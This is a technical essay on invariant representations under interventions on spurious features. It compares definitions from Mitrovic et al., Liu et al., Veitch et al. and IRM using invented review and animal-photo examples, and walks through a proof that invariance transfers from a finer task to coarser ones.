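# Invariant representations under interventions on spurious patterns, and when invariance on one task carries over to others

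## Spurious patterns, causal graphs and interventions

A spurious pattern is a feature of the data that helps to predict a label but plays no part in determining it. Suppose a program has to judge a reviewer's opinion of the burgers from the sentence "Tasty burgers and crispy fries". The word "tasty" determines the answer. "Crispy" describes the fries, but it tends to appear when the burgers are good too, so a program that learns from examples may rely on it. *Towards Robust Aspect-based Sentiment Analysis through Non-counterfactual Augmentations* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2023) opens with this example. The sentence comes from *Tasty Burgers, Soggy Fries*, in which Xing, Jin and colleagues (2020) measured how often a reviewer's opinion of one item, such as the fries, reveals their opinion of another.

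Aspect-based sentiment analysis is the task of judging a writer's attitude to one named aspect of a thing, such as a restaurant's burgers or a laptop's battery. Xing and colleagues examined the most widely used test data for this task and found that in 83.9% of the laptop instances and 79.6% of the restaurant instances, the writer felt the same way about every aspect in the sentence. A program that ignores the named aspect and judges the whole sentence can therefore do well on these tests, and the one they built for comparison did. On the instances where the named aspect's sentiment differed from all the others (59 for laptops and 122 for restaurants), the best model's accuracy fell from 78.53% to 59.32% for laptops and from 86.70% to 63.93% for restaurants. These subsets are small, and mixed reviews may be harder for other reasons, but reliance on the wrong words would produce this kind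 of drop.

The input X is what the program receives, here the sentence, and the target Y is what it must predict, here the sentiment towards the burgers. The core part C is the part of the input that determines Y. The spurious variable S is a part that does not cause Y but may help to predict it in the training data. Both C and S are latent, meaning that the program is not told which parts of the input belong to which. Mitrovic, McWilliams and colleagues (2020) call C "content" and S "style" in *Representation Learning via Invariant Causal Mechanisms*, which inspired Liu and colleagues. When the task is to tell dogs from giraffes in photographs, the parts of the animals are content, and the background, the lighting and the camera lens are style. A representation R(X) is a function of the input on which a model bases its predictions, usually a list of numbers that a neural network computes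 from the sentence or picture.

### Seeing a value and setting it

A conditional distribution gives the probability of each value of one variable, given the value of another. For example, in each of 1,000 invented reviews, the burgers are tasty or bland and the fries are crispy or soggy. A reader labels each review's attitude to the burgers as positive or negative. Readers give a positive label to 90% of the reviews with tasty burgers and to 10% of those with bland ones (some reviewers are sarcastic, and some readers make mistakes).

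| Burgers (C) | Fries (S) | Reviews | Positive labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| tasty | crispy | 400 | 360 |
| tasty | soggy | 100 | 90 |
| bland | crispy | 100 | 10 |
| bland | soggy | 400 | 40 |

Of the 500 reviews with crispy fries, 370 have a positive label, so P(Y = positive | S = crispy) is 0.74. For soggy fries the figure is 130 out of 500, or 0.26. The fries therefore help predict the label, but they add nothing once the burgers are known. Whether the fries are crispy or soggy, the share of positive labels is 0.9 among reviews with tasty burgers and 0.1 among those with bland burgers. Y is then conditionally independent of S given C, which means that P(Y | C, S) = P(Y | C). This does not always hold. *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* (2025) follows earlier work in calling the core features "fully informative" when it does, and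 "partially informative" when S still helps predict Y given C.

Suppose an editor changes all 1,000 reviews to say the fries are crispy. The words about the burgers and the readers' habits stay the same. Then 500 reviews get a positive label (450 with tasty burgers, 50 with bland), so P(Y = positive | do(S = crispy)) is 0.5, whereas P(Y = positive | S = crispy) is 0.74. Conditioning on S = crispy selects the reviews that already mentioned crispy fries, and most of those come from kitchens that also make good burgers. The intervention do(S = crispy) puts the word in every review regardless of the kitchen, so S no longer depends on its usual causes. The blog post *ML beyond Curve Fitting* makes the same point with a barometer, whose reading is a good guide to the pressure in a tank even though moving the needle doesn't change the pressure.

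In a system of equations where each variable is a function of its direct causes and some noise, the do-operator sets a variable by replacing its equation with a constant and leaving every other equation unchanged. Pearl (2014), in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, traces the idea to a 1943 paper by the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo. Haavelmo worked out what would happen if a government held national income at a given level by adjusting its own spending, while consumers and investors behaved as before. In 1960 Strotz and Wold simplified this to "wiping out" the variable's equation. In 1993 Pearl and, separately, Spirtes and colleagues extended it to graphs, where it means removing every arrow that points into the variable.

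### The graph behind the theorems

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. The one that Mitrovic and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both assume has four nodes and three arrows:

- C → X and S → X: the core part and the spurious variable together make up the input.
- C → Y: the core part determines the target.

The arrows that are absent matter just as much. There is none from S to Y, since swapping "crispy" for "soggy" does not alter what the reviewer thinks of the burgers. There is also none between C and S, and no common cause behind them, so the two are independent. Mitrovic and colleagues gloss this as the assumption that style can change while content stays put. C and S do share an effect, X, but that does not make them dependent until someone conditions on it. (Someone who knows that a review contains exactly one kind word, and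 learns that the fries got it, can infer that the burgers did not.)

In this graph, Y is independent of S given C. Y is also independent of S without conditioning on C, because Y depends only on C and C is unrelated to S. Crispy fries would then not help predict Y, and the 0.74 above would be 0.5. Neither the invented reviews nor the real ones that Xing and colleagues counted fit the graph. One way to keep the graph is to read it as describing the data after someone has set S without regard to anything else, as do(S = s) does. Whether the theorems hold when C and S are correlated in the training data is a serious question, discussed in a later section.

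### Why causal relations survive interventions

Both theorems rely on the principle that the distribution of a variable given all its direct causes stays the same when someone intervenes elsewhere in the system. In the graph above, C is the only direct cause of Y, so P(Y | C) is the same whatever value anyone gives to S. In the invented reviews, the editor's work changes the figure 0.74 but not the figures 0.9 and 0.1. The principle is almost a tautology given the definition of the do-operator, since an intervention on S does not change the equation for Y. The substantive claim is that real systems can be separated into equations that can be changed one at a time.

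Haavelmo (1944), in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, argued for that claim under the name "autonomy", a term he credited to a 1938 memorandum by Ragnar Frisch. He used the example of a car, where speed tests on a flat, dry road would give an accurate relation between pressure on the gas pedal and top speed. A driver could get by on that relation, but it has very little autonomy because a change in any working part of the car might upset it. The laws of friction and thermodynamics have a lot of autonomy because they describe some parts of the mechanism regardless of what happens in the others.

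He made the same point in algebra. A system of equations can be solved so that each variable it determines is a function of the variables given from outside. The solution describes the data as well as the original equations do. If we replace one of the original equations, the others still hold by construction, but any or all of the formulas in the solution may fail.

Haavelmo also saw that a spurious relation can fit the data better than the real one. In his example, a demand function is true of consumers, but prices and incomes happen to follow regular paths while the economist is collecting data. A second equation of the same form, with different coefficients, may then fit the data even more closely, but it breaks down as soon as prices move in some other way. He also distinguished autonomy from persistence, since a relation can last for years because nothing has disturbed it. In the same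 way, "crispy" will keep predicting good burgers for as long as most kitchens are good at everything or bad at everything. Haavelmo thought that no analysis of the equations could show which relations are autonomous. Identifying them took factual knowledge and intuition, and he called it an art. The same goes for the causal graph in the previous section, which is an assumption about how reviews or photographs come about.

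For a long time, the principle was used only to make stable predictions from known causes. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, instead used stability to find the causes. Their method, invariant causal prediction, needs data on a target and candidate predictors from several environments. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, gives as examples ten countries, or successive blocks of time in an economic series. For each subset of the predictors, the method tests whether the distribution of the target given that subset is the same in every environment. It then keeps only the predictors that belong to every subset that passes.

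The true set of direct causes will pass with high probability, say 95%. Whenever it does, every predictor the method returns belongs to that set, so with at least that probability the method returns no false causes. It may, however, miss true ones. For example, if the environments do not differ, every subset passes, including the empty one, and the method returns nothing.

One example in Peters and colleagues comes from gene-knockout experiments. The activity of the gene YMR321C varies more in the knockout data than in the undisturbed data, so the empty set of predictors fails the invariance test. The difference is no longer significant once the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, is taken into account, which makes that gene a plausible cause. The experimenter doesn't need to know which variables were disturbed in each environment, but the guarantee requires that nothing has interfered with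 the target's own mechanism. A set of predictors that leaves out some of the direct causes may not be invariant.

*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) applies the principle well outside economics and genetics, to the written rationales of language models. A rationale that works as a procedure for reaching the answer should still produce correct answers on neighbouring inputs, while one that only justifies an answer after the fact should do worse.

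Invariant causal prediction works with measured variables, but C and S are unmeasured. In *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning*, Bing, Wahl and colleagues (2023) proved that invariance alone is not enough to recover latent causes. Any reversible recoding of the causes leaves the predictions exactly the same if the predictor undoes it. They point out that this does no harm when predicting Y, because only the combination of representation and predictor matters. However, a representation that gives stable predictions need not be a legible copy of C.

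Researchers also cannot set S directly in a photograph, so they use data augmentation, an edit of the input meant to change S and leave C alone. For example, they might turn a picture grey or add a clause about the service to a review of the burgers.

### One target in many conditions, or many targets

The environments in invariant causal prediction all share a single target, though some of the literature confusingly calls them tasks. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, use "task" and "domain" interchangeably, and their tasks share the same kind of input and the same target but have different data distributions. They prove that if the target's distribution conditional on a subset of predictors is the same in every task, a predictor which uses only that subset has the smallest possible worst-case error over new distributions with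 the same invariance. They acknowledge that one can test the invariance on the distributions at hand but must assume that it holds in a new one, because training data cannot be used to check this.

From here on, a task means a target. Judging the burgers in reviews from Leeds and then in reviews from Lagos is one task under two conditions, while judging the burgers, judging the fries and guessing the star rating are three tasks. A single edit to a review is an intervention for all three, though "crispy" stops being spurious when the fries are the target, a complication discussed later. The distinction between tasks and conditions is easy to miss when reading Mitrovic and colleagues, who let their family of targets, Y_1 to Y_T, stand for a set of environments or a set of tasks.

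The difference matters because people usually train a representation on a single reference task, Y^R, often chosen for its cheap labels, and hope to reuse it on tasks they did not have in mind at the time. Success on Y^R under many conditions is evidence about Y^R, but extending the conclusion to other tasks requires an argument. Mitrovic and colleagues and Liu and colleagues each offer a theorem for this. Roughly, R(X) is invariant for a task when the distribution of the target given R(X) stays the same whatever value someone sets S to. If R(X) is invariant for one task, for which others must it be invariant?

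## What it means for a representation to be invariant

The two papers make the rough definition of an invariant representation precise in slightly different ways. Mitrovic and colleagues compare one intervention with another. They call R(X) an invariant representation for Y if, for every pair of values s_i and s_j that S can take,

P(Y | R(X)) under do(S = s_i) = P(Y | R(X)) under do(S = s_j).

Liu and colleagues compare each intervention with the data as they come. For every value s, they require

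P(Y | R(X)) = P(Y | do(S = s), R(X)).

In both formulas, the intervention happens before R(X) is computed. Suppose an editor writes "crispy fries" into every review, and a program computes R(X) from the edited text. Among the edited reviews with a given value of R(X), some proportion have a positive label. Mitrovic and colleagues require this proportion to be the same as if the editor had written "soggy fries" everywhere. Liu and colleagues require it to be the same as among the unedited reviews with that value of R(X).

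### When the definitions agree

If every intervention gives the same distribution as the untouched data, all interventions give the same distribution. So Liu and colleagues' condition implies Mitrovic and colleagues', at least where all the probabilities are defined. The converse holds if S has no causes and every value of R(X) can occur under every value of S.

Chevalley, Bunne and colleagues (2022), in *Invariant Causal Mechanisms through Distribution Matching*, point out that intervening on a variable without causes is equivalent to conditioning on it, since it has no incoming arrows to remove. The untouched data are then a mixture of interventions, and

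P(Y | R(X) = r) = Σ_s P(S = s | R(X) = r) × P(Y | R(X) = r, do(S = s)).

The right-hand side is a weighted average. If Mitrovic and colleagues' condition holds, all the values being averaged are equal, so the average equals that same value, as Liu and colleagues require. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) provides another way to see this. It defines a perfect intervention as replacing a variable's mechanism with any fixed distribution that does not depend on the variable's causes. The intervention do(S = s) is the special case where s has probability one. A variable with no causes already behaves as if someone were setting it at random.

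Hidden causes count too. In the invented reviews of the previous section, the quality of the kitchen affects both the burgers and the fries, and the formula fails. (A cause of S that has nothing to do with C, R(X) or Y would do no harm.)

The other requirement, overlap, guarantees that all these probabilities are defined. If R(X) can never equal r under do(S = s), then P(Y | R(X) = r) is undefined under that intervention. When S has no causes and there is overlap, both definitions hold exactly when Y is independent of S given R(X), which we could check in observational data if S were measured.

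Both definitions reject a review that says only whether the burgers and the fries were equally good. Suppose burgers and fries are each good half the time, independently of each other, and the label is positive exactly when the burgers are good. In the untouched data, half of the "equally good" reviews have a positive label, so the phrase doesn't indicate whether the burgers are good. If someone makes all the fries crispy, "equally good" means that the burgers are good, and the proportion of positive labels among those reviews is 1. If someone makes all the fries soggy, it means that the burgers are bad, and the proportion is 0. The 0.5 in the untouched data is the average of these two proportions.

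This example satisfies the causal graph in both papers, since C and S are independent and S does not cause Y. But the graph alone does not imply P(Y | X) = P(Y | do(S = s), X) for the whole input X, though Liu and colleagues treat it as a consequence. The equation follows only with a further assumption, such as that C can be worked out exactly from X.

### When S has causes

Now let C be 1 for tasty burgers and 0 for bland ones, with equal probability, and let Y = C. S agrees with C 90% of the time, because kitchens that make tasty burgers tend to make good fries too. The input is X = (A, S), where A is a vague remark about the burgers that agrees with C 80% of the time. The errors in A are independent of the fries.

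One possible representation is the whole input, R(X) = X. Out of 1,000 reviews, 370 have A = 1 and S = 1, and 360 of these have Y = 1, so P(Y = 1 | X) is 0.97. Another 130 have A = 1 and S = 0, and only 40 of these have Y = 1, so the probability is 0.31. If someone sets S to the same value in all 1,000 reviews, whether 1 or 0, then 500 have A = 1 and 400 of these have Y = 1, so the probability is 0.80. The table gives P(Y = 1 | X) for all four inputs.

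| A | S | Untouched data | do(S = 1) | do(S = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.80 | cannot occur |
| 1 | 0 | 0.31 | cannot occur | 0.80 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.20 | cannot occur |
| 0 | 0 | 0.03 | cannot occur | 0.20 |

R(X) = X fails Liu and colleagues' test because 0.97 is not 0.80. It passes Mitrovic and colleagues' test only because no value of X occurs under both interventions, which leaves nothing to compare. R(X) = A passes both tests, because P(Y = 1 | A = 1) is 0.80 and P(Y = 1 | A = 0) is 0.20 in the untouched data and under both interventions.

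Liu and colleagues' test gives the more useful result here. The best guess from the whole input is to repeat S, which is right 90% of the time in the untouched data and 50% of the time once someone sets S. The best guess from A is right 80% of the time in both. P(Y | C) never changes in this example, but the best predictor does, because the input contains only part of what determines Y, and S carries some information about the rest. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) makes the general point that an invariant mechanism need not give an invariant best predictor when some of the relevant causes are latent.

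A definition of invariance is defective if a representation can satisfy it vacuously. Even R(X) = S, which consists of nothing but the spurious variable, would pass Mitrovic and colleagues' test this way. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) explicitly adopts the lenient reading for its own notion of invariance, which applies only to values of the representation that occur in the environments being compared. The alternative is to add overlap to the definition. The values then need only be possible under each intervention, and they may be common under one and rare under another. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) makes the same distinction for transfer between domains, where overlap is enough and the frequencies need not be equal.

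However, the two definitions can still differ when there is overlap. Suppose the review doesn't report the fries exactly but includes a remark T that agrees with S 90% of the time, and let R(X) = (A, T). All four combinations of A and T can occur whatever value someone gives S. Under either intervention T is unrelated to C, so P(Y = 1 | A = 1, T) is 0.80 for both values of T, and the representation passes Mitrovic and colleagues' test in full. In the untouched data, the same probability is 0.95 when T = 1 and 0.47 when T = 0. A predictor trained on those data would therefore learn the wrong probabilities for whenever someone sets S.

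So the disagreement comes from the causes of S, and the missing overlap only makes it more obvious. Mitrovic and colleagues guarantee that a predictor trained under one intervention stays correct under another. Extending that guarantee to a predictor trained on data without interventions also requires their assumption that C and S are independent.

### What an invariant representation may lack or keep

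A representation that outputs the same number for every input is invariant under both definitions. P(Y | R(X)) is then just P(Y), which interventions on S do not change because S does not cause Y. There is also full overlap, but the representation is useless for predicting Y. Arjovsky and colleagues observe that a regression on no features is invariant but predicts poorly, and they look for a representation that is invariant and predicts well. Chevalley and colleagues note that a constant always satisfies their constraint as well. The usual remedy is to look for the most predictive representation among the invariant ones.

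An invariant representation may also preserve S. Suppose the remark about the burgers is always right, so that A = C, and again let R(X) = X. Then P(Y = 1 | C = 1, S) is 1 and P(Y = 1 | C = 0, S) is 0, whatever value S has and however S got it. The whole input therefore passes Liu and colleagues' test, even though S can be read directly from it. It also passes Mitrovic and colleagues' test, but vacuously, as before. The same is true of the invented reviews in the previous section, where the fries give no further information about Y once the burgers are known.

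The definitions constrain the distribution of Y given R(X), but not what else R(X) contains or how a particular predictor uses it. A predictor trained on a few dozen reviews might still rely on S, which predicts Y correctly 90% of the time, and S may be useful to someone who reuses the representation for another task.

An invariant representation can be built from effects of the response Y, not only its causes. For example, a reviewer who liked the burgers might sign off with "see you next week". The sign-off is an effect of the reviewer's opinion, and changing the fries doesn't alter the relation between the two. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) separates this broad "predictive" invariance from a stricter kind that admits only variables that help produce the response. The broad kind is enough for predicting Y under interventions on S, but it would not be enough under interventions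 on the sign-off.

### Conditions on the representation itself

Other definitions constrain R(X) directly. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) expresses many of them in one formula, which measures how much a statistic differs between two related conditions. The statistic may be, for example, the value for each input or the distribution of values over all inputs.

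Chevalley and colleagues define invariance by the distribution of R(X), without reference to the target. R(X) is invariant to S if S has no total causal effect on it, which means that R(X) has the same distribution whatever value someone gives S. This condition neither implies the definitions above nor follows from them. The whole input with A = C passes Liu and colleagues' test, but S affects it. The review that records only whether the burgers and fries were equally good meets Chevalley and colleagues' condition, because it reads "equally good" half the time whether the fries are crispy or soggy. It fails Liu and colleagues' test because "equally good" implies good burgers when the fries are crispy and bad burgers when they are soggy.

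Chevalley and colleagues argue that this kind of invariance can reduce predictive power, because some features of the input depend on both the target and the nuisance variable (the one to be ignored). They tested their training method on artificial data with three features: one depended on the target, one on the nuisance variable, and one on both. With the strongest penalty, a second program could predict the nuisance variable no better than chance, but accuracy on the target was only 54.2%. They attribute the low accuracy to a strong correlation between the two variables. In their equations, though, the variables are independent coin flips, and a predictor that used only the first feature would be right about 69% of the time. An invariant representation of these data could therefore have done considerably better, and most of the loss came from the training method.

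Counterfactual invariance applies to single inputs. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) write X(s) for the input that would have occurred had S been s and everything else been the same. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant if f(X(s)) = f(X(s')) for all s and s', except perhaps in cases of probability zero. The same definition works for a representation. They were thinking of stress tests such as changing "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" and checking that the predicted sentiment doesn't change.

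If a representation is counterfactually invariant, then S has no total effect on it. The converse is false. In the example of the review that compares burgers and fries, changing the fries always changes the output for that review, but the distribution of outputs over all reviews stays the same.

A counterfactually invariant representation also satisfies both definitions of an invariant representation, even when S has causes. If R(X) would have been the same whatever the value of S, then setting S does not change R(X). Setting S does not change Y either, because S is not a cause of Y. Each case therefore has the same R(X) and Y with or without the intervention, so the distribution of Y given R(X) is also the same. Overlap holds because the values of R(X) are the same under every intervention.

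The table shows the results of four tests on the examples so far. C and S agree 90% of the time in every row except the last, where they are independent.

| Representation | Mitrovic and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | No total effect of S | Counterfactual invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a constant | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| A (right 80% of the time) | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| A and S | empty pass | fail | fail | fail |
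| A and T (a noisy report of S) | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| C and S | empty pass | pass | fail | fail |
| whether burgers and fries are equally good | fail | fail | pass | fail |

### Counterfactual invariance and ordinary data

Nobody observes the same review with both kinds of fries, so Veitch and colleagues worked out which independences a counterfactually invariant predictor must satisfy in ordinary data, and trained models to satisfy them. Which independences apply depends on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text, as a later section explains. Veitch and colleagues acknowledged that a predictor could satisfy these independences without being counterfactually invariant.

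In *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, Fawkes and Evans (2023) measure the degree of counterfactual invariance by the probability that the output would stay the same if S changed. They prove that no set of conditional independences bounds this probability, even for an output with only two values.

The proof uses two binary variables, the fries S and the output R. Suppose R is 1 in half of the reviews with crispy fries and in half of those with soggy fries, so that R and S are independent. Each review follows one of four rules: R is always 0, R is always 1, R copies S, or R is the reverse of S. If half of the reviews follow "always 0" and half follow "always 1", the output never changes when someone changes the fries. If half follow "copy" and half follow "reverse", it always changes. Both mixtures produce the same observed data, and other mixtures that also produce it give every probability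 of a change between 0 and 1.

An even split is the worst case. If the output were 1 in 90% of reviews regardless of the fries, changing the fries could alter it in at most 20% of them. That limit comes from the uneven split, because independence alone doesn't limit how often the output changes.

Fawkes and Evans also proved that among discrete models that satisfy the independences, the counterfactually invariant ones have measure zero, so picking parameters at random would almost never produce one. For almost all discrete models, the only counterfactually invariant functions are those that use no variable downstream of S. If every measured variable is downstream of S, only constant functions are counterfactually invariant.

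Lighting affects every pixel of a photograph, but an invariant representation may still exist, because "almost all" leaves out exact cancellations. Fawkes and Evans give an example in which S adds either 0 or 2 to a number, and the output depends only on whether the number is odd or even. Random parameters would not produce such a cancellation, but physical regularities sometimes do. For instance, if brighter light adds the same amount to every pixel, the differences between neighbouring pixels stay the same. Whether a given nuisance cancels exactly depends on how cameras and lamps behave, so a theorem about randomly chosen models can't settle it.

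The result also matters less to someone who can edit inputs. A researcher can run R on a review with "crispy" and again with "soggy" and compare the outputs. If the edit changes only S, the comparison is direct evidence about counterfactual invariance. The result also does not apply to the definitions of Mitrovic and colleagues and Liu and colleagues, which compare distributions. When S has no causes, ordinary data on S, R(X) and Y are enough to determine whether a representation meets those definitions.

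### One best predictor for many environments

Arjovsky and colleagues work with a set of environments, as in invariant causal prediction, instead of interventions on S. They use invariant risk minimization (IRM) to look for a representation on which the same predictor is the best possible in every environment. For two common measures of error, squared error and cross-entropy, the best predictor outputs the average of Y given R(X). This average must then be the same in any two environments for every value of R(X) found in both. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) likewise gives an equivalent condition on every pair of environments.

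When Y is 0 or 1, its average is the probability that Y = 1. So if the environments are do(S = 0) and do(S = 1), requiring a shared best predictor is equivalent to Mitrovic and colleagues' condition under its lenient reading. Adding the untouched data as a third environment makes the requirement equivalent to Liu and colleagues' condition.

With other targets the requirement is weaker. In the main example of Arjovsky and colleagues, Y equals X1 plus noise, and X2 equals Y plus more noise. X1 and the noise in Y both have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. Regressing Y on X1 alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both environments, so the best predictor based on X1 is the same in both. Regressing Y on both variables gives X2 a coefficient of 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second. The distribution of Y given X1 still differs between the environments, because its variance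 doubles. *Causality-oriented robustness* (2023) distinguishes invariance of the distribution and of the average from invariance of the prediction error. X1 does not give an invariant prediction error, since the expected squared error is 10 in the first environment and 20 in the second.

Environments may also be too alike to expose a spurious pattern. Suppose crispy fries go with good burgers 90% of the time in one city and 80% in another, while friendly staff go with good burgers 70% of the time in both. Comparing the cities shows that crispy fries are an unreliable clue to good burgers, but friendly staff still look like a stable one.

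In *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022) proved that the best "invariant" predictor uses a function of the spurious features if that function keeps a stable relation to the target across all the groups being compared. Intervening on the staff's manners would have exposed the problem.

Environments can also differ in ways that no intervention on S would produce. The remark A is right 80% of the time. Suppose that in a second city 80% of restaurants make tasty burgers, instead of half. P(Y = 1 | A = 1) then rises from 0.80 to 0.94, so no single predictor based on A gives the right probabilities in both cities, even though S has no influence on A and A passes all four tests in the table. An intervention on the fries could not cause this change, because it doesn't affect the proportion of tasty burgers.

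Chen and colleagues therefore require the groups to contain the labels in equal proportions. They found that a popular way of splitting data into groups breaks this rule on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for testing whether one sentence follows from the other. The ratio of one label to another was 2.87 in one group and 0.17 in the other.

A hidden cause of the target can have a similar effect. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) points out that the distribution of Y given its observed causes can change between environments when the relation between its observed and unobserved causes changes, even if the mechanism that produces Y from all its causes stays the same.

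Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, asked which of these notions is right for which problem. They take counterfactual invariance as the goal and assume that environments differ only in the distribution of a hidden common cause of S and Y. Three families of causal structure fit this assumption, and in each of them a counterfactually invariant representation leaves a different trace in the data:

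- If the target causes the input, as when an eye disease changes a photograph of the retina, the distribution of R(X) given Y is the same in every environment.
- If the input influences the target and the hidden cause also affects the target directly, as when cheerful readers give more "helpful" votes, the distribution of R(X) is the same.
- If the input contains both causes and effects of the target, as a battery of medical tests does, the distribution of Y given R(X) is the same.

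Only the trace for medical tests has the form that IRM looks for. A method that enforces the wrong trace works against the goal and may even make a model depend more on S.

Wang and Veitch showed this with two binary features. One agreed with the target 75% of the time in every environment. The other agreed with it 80% to 95% of the time in four training environments but 10% of the time in the test environment. When the target caused both features and its frequency varied between environments, IRM produced a predictor that still used the unstable feature. Based on the outputs they report, it would be right about 43% of the time in the test environment. Reweighting the examples so that the target was equally common in every environment raised accuracy to 75%, the best possible. When the stable feature caused the target instead, plain IRM reached 75%, but with reweighting the predictor output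 zero for every input.

Data augmentation avoids the choice between these conditions, at least in theory. Wang and Veitch proved that forcing the representation to be the same before and after each edit yields the best counterfactually invariant predictor in all three families, provided that the edits change only the part of the input that S affects and together cover every value of S. In practice, nobody can list every value of a variable they have not identified, and an edit that looks harmless may change the correct answer. For example, altering the colours in a photograph of a bird can change which species it shows.

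## Why invariance passes from a finer task to a coarser one

Anyone who can name an animal's breed can also say whether it is a dog or a cat. Mitrovic and colleagues use this relation between tasks to prove that a representation that is invariant for a fine-grained task, such as naming the breed, is also invariant for every coarser version of it, such as telling dogs from cats.

### Tasks as partitions

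A task gives each example one label, so it partitions the data into classes. "Dog or cat" divides a set of photographs into two classes, and "which breed?" divides the same photographs into many more. Mitrovic and colleagues call one task finer than another if each of its classes lies wholly inside a class of the other, and they call the finer task's partition a refinement of the coarser one's. Every class of the coarser task is therefore a union of classes of the finer one, as the class of dogs is the union of all the dog breeds.

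*Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Causal Regularisation* (Bevilacqua, Nikiforou and colleagues, 2023) states the same definition in terms of labels. The reference task Y^R refines a task Y_t if any two examples with the same label in Y^R also have the same label in Y_t. A function g then maps each finer label to a coarser one, so Y_t = g(Y^R). For example, g(pug) = dog and g(Siamese) = cat.

Two tasks may each be coarser than a third without either refining the other. Mitrovic and colleagues illustrate this with one task that sorts pictures into aquatic and non-aquatic and another that sorts them into animals and non-animals. Neither label determines the other, because a dolphin and a dog are both animals but only the dolphin is aquatic, while a dolphin and a ship are both aquatic but only the dolphin is an animal. The task with four classes (aquatic animals, aquatic non-animals, non-aquatic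 animals and non-aquatic non-animals) refines both. It is the coarsest task that does, because any label that determines both answers also determines which of the four classes a picture belongs to.

They credit the idea to *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014), which compares two partitions of a set of images for a single behaviour. The observational partition groups images that go with the same probability of the behaviour when someone only observes them. The causal partition groups images that produce the same probability when an experimenter chooses which image to show. In the paper's running example, a horizontal bar in an image makes the behaviour more likely. A vertical bar has no effect, but a hidden cause produces both the vertical bar and the behaviour. The observational partition therefore has four groups, one for each combination of bars, while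 the causal partition has two, images with a horizontal bar and images without one.

Chalupka and colleagues proved that the causal partition is a coarsening of the observational one for all models except a set of measure zero. An experimenter can then test one image from each observational group instead of every image. Mitrovic and colleagues borrowed the vocabulary and the idea of partitions, but their partitions come from the labels of different tasks, and their proof doesn't use the coarsening result.

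Because the definition refers to a particular set of data, one task can refine another by accident. If every pug in the set is asleep and every other animal is awake, then breed refines "asleep or awake" in that set, even though many pugs elsewhere are awake. The theorem requires g to hold for every picture the probabilities cover, including edited ones, and for the labels as people record them. If one person names the breeds and a less careful person sorts the same photographs into dogs and cats, the second person may label some pugs as cats.

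### The theorem and its proof

Let Y^R be a refinement of every task in the family Y_1 to Y_T. By Theorem 1 in Mitrovic and colleagues, if R(X) is an invariant representation for Y^R under interventions on S, then it is also one for every task in the family.

In an invented example, a collection has 1,000 photographs of four breeds, some with dark coats and some with pale ones.

| Breed | Photographs | Dark coat | Pale coat |
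|---|---|---|---|
| Scottish terrier (dog) | 350 | 250 | 100 |
| Pug (dog) | 350 | 100 | 250 |
| Persian (cat) | 150 | 100 | 50 |
| Siamese (cat) | 150 | 50 | 100 |

The spurious variable S is the background, which an editor can make pale or dark without changing the animal. Let R(X) record whether the coat is dark. Among the 500 animals with dark coats, the two dog breeds have probabilities 0.5 and 0.2, and the two cat breeds have probabilities 0.2 and 0.1. The editor's choice of background changes none of these probabilities, so R(X) is invariant for breed. The probability of "dog" is the sum of the two dog-breed probabilities, 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, so it doesn't change with the background either.

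In the general proof, P_i and P_j denote probabilities under the interventions that set S to s_i and s_j, respectively. Let r be a value of R(X), y a label of the coarse task and k a label of the fine one. The proof starts from the probability of y under s_i and shows that it equals the probability of y under s_j.

1. Split the probability of y according to the fine label:
P_i(Y_t = y | R(X) = r) = Σ_k P_i(Y_t = y | Y^R = k, R(X) = r) × P_i(Y^R = k | R(X) = r).
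This is the law of total probability, which holds for any variables.

2. Drop R(X) from the first factor:
= Σ_k P_i(Y_t = y | Y^R = k) × P_i(Y^R = k | R(X) = r).
This requires that, once Y^R is known, R(X) gives no further information about Y_t.

3. Drop the intervention from the first factor:
= Σ_k P(Y_t = y | Y^R = k) × P_i(Y^R = k | R(X) = r).
This requires that the relation between the two labels does not depend on S.

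4. Replace s_i with s_j in the second factor:
= Σ_k P(Y_t = y | Y^R = k) × P_j(Y^R = k | R(X) = r).
This is the assumption that R(X) is invariant for Y^R.

5. Run the first three steps backwards under s_j:
= P_j(Y_t = y | R(X) = r).

In their printed proof, Mitrovic and colleagues take the first two steps in a single equality. They justify the other equalities but not dropping R(X), which is the only step that could fail when S affects neither label. The step is valid because Y^R refines Y_t. Once a picture's breed is known to be pug, the probability of "dog" is 1, and neither the colour of the coat nor the background changes that. In general, P_i(Y_t = y | Y^R = k, R(X) = r) is 1 if g(k) = y and 0 otherwise, whatever r and s_i are. Dropping R(X) and the intervention therefore leaves this probability unchanged, and the proof reduces to adding up the probabilities of the fine labels that g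 maps to y.

This shorter argument doesn't use the causal graph, so it holds even if C and S have a common cause or nobody knows which parts of the picture are core. Those matters affect whether R(X) is invariant for the breed task, but not whether that invariance passes to the task of telling dogs from cats.

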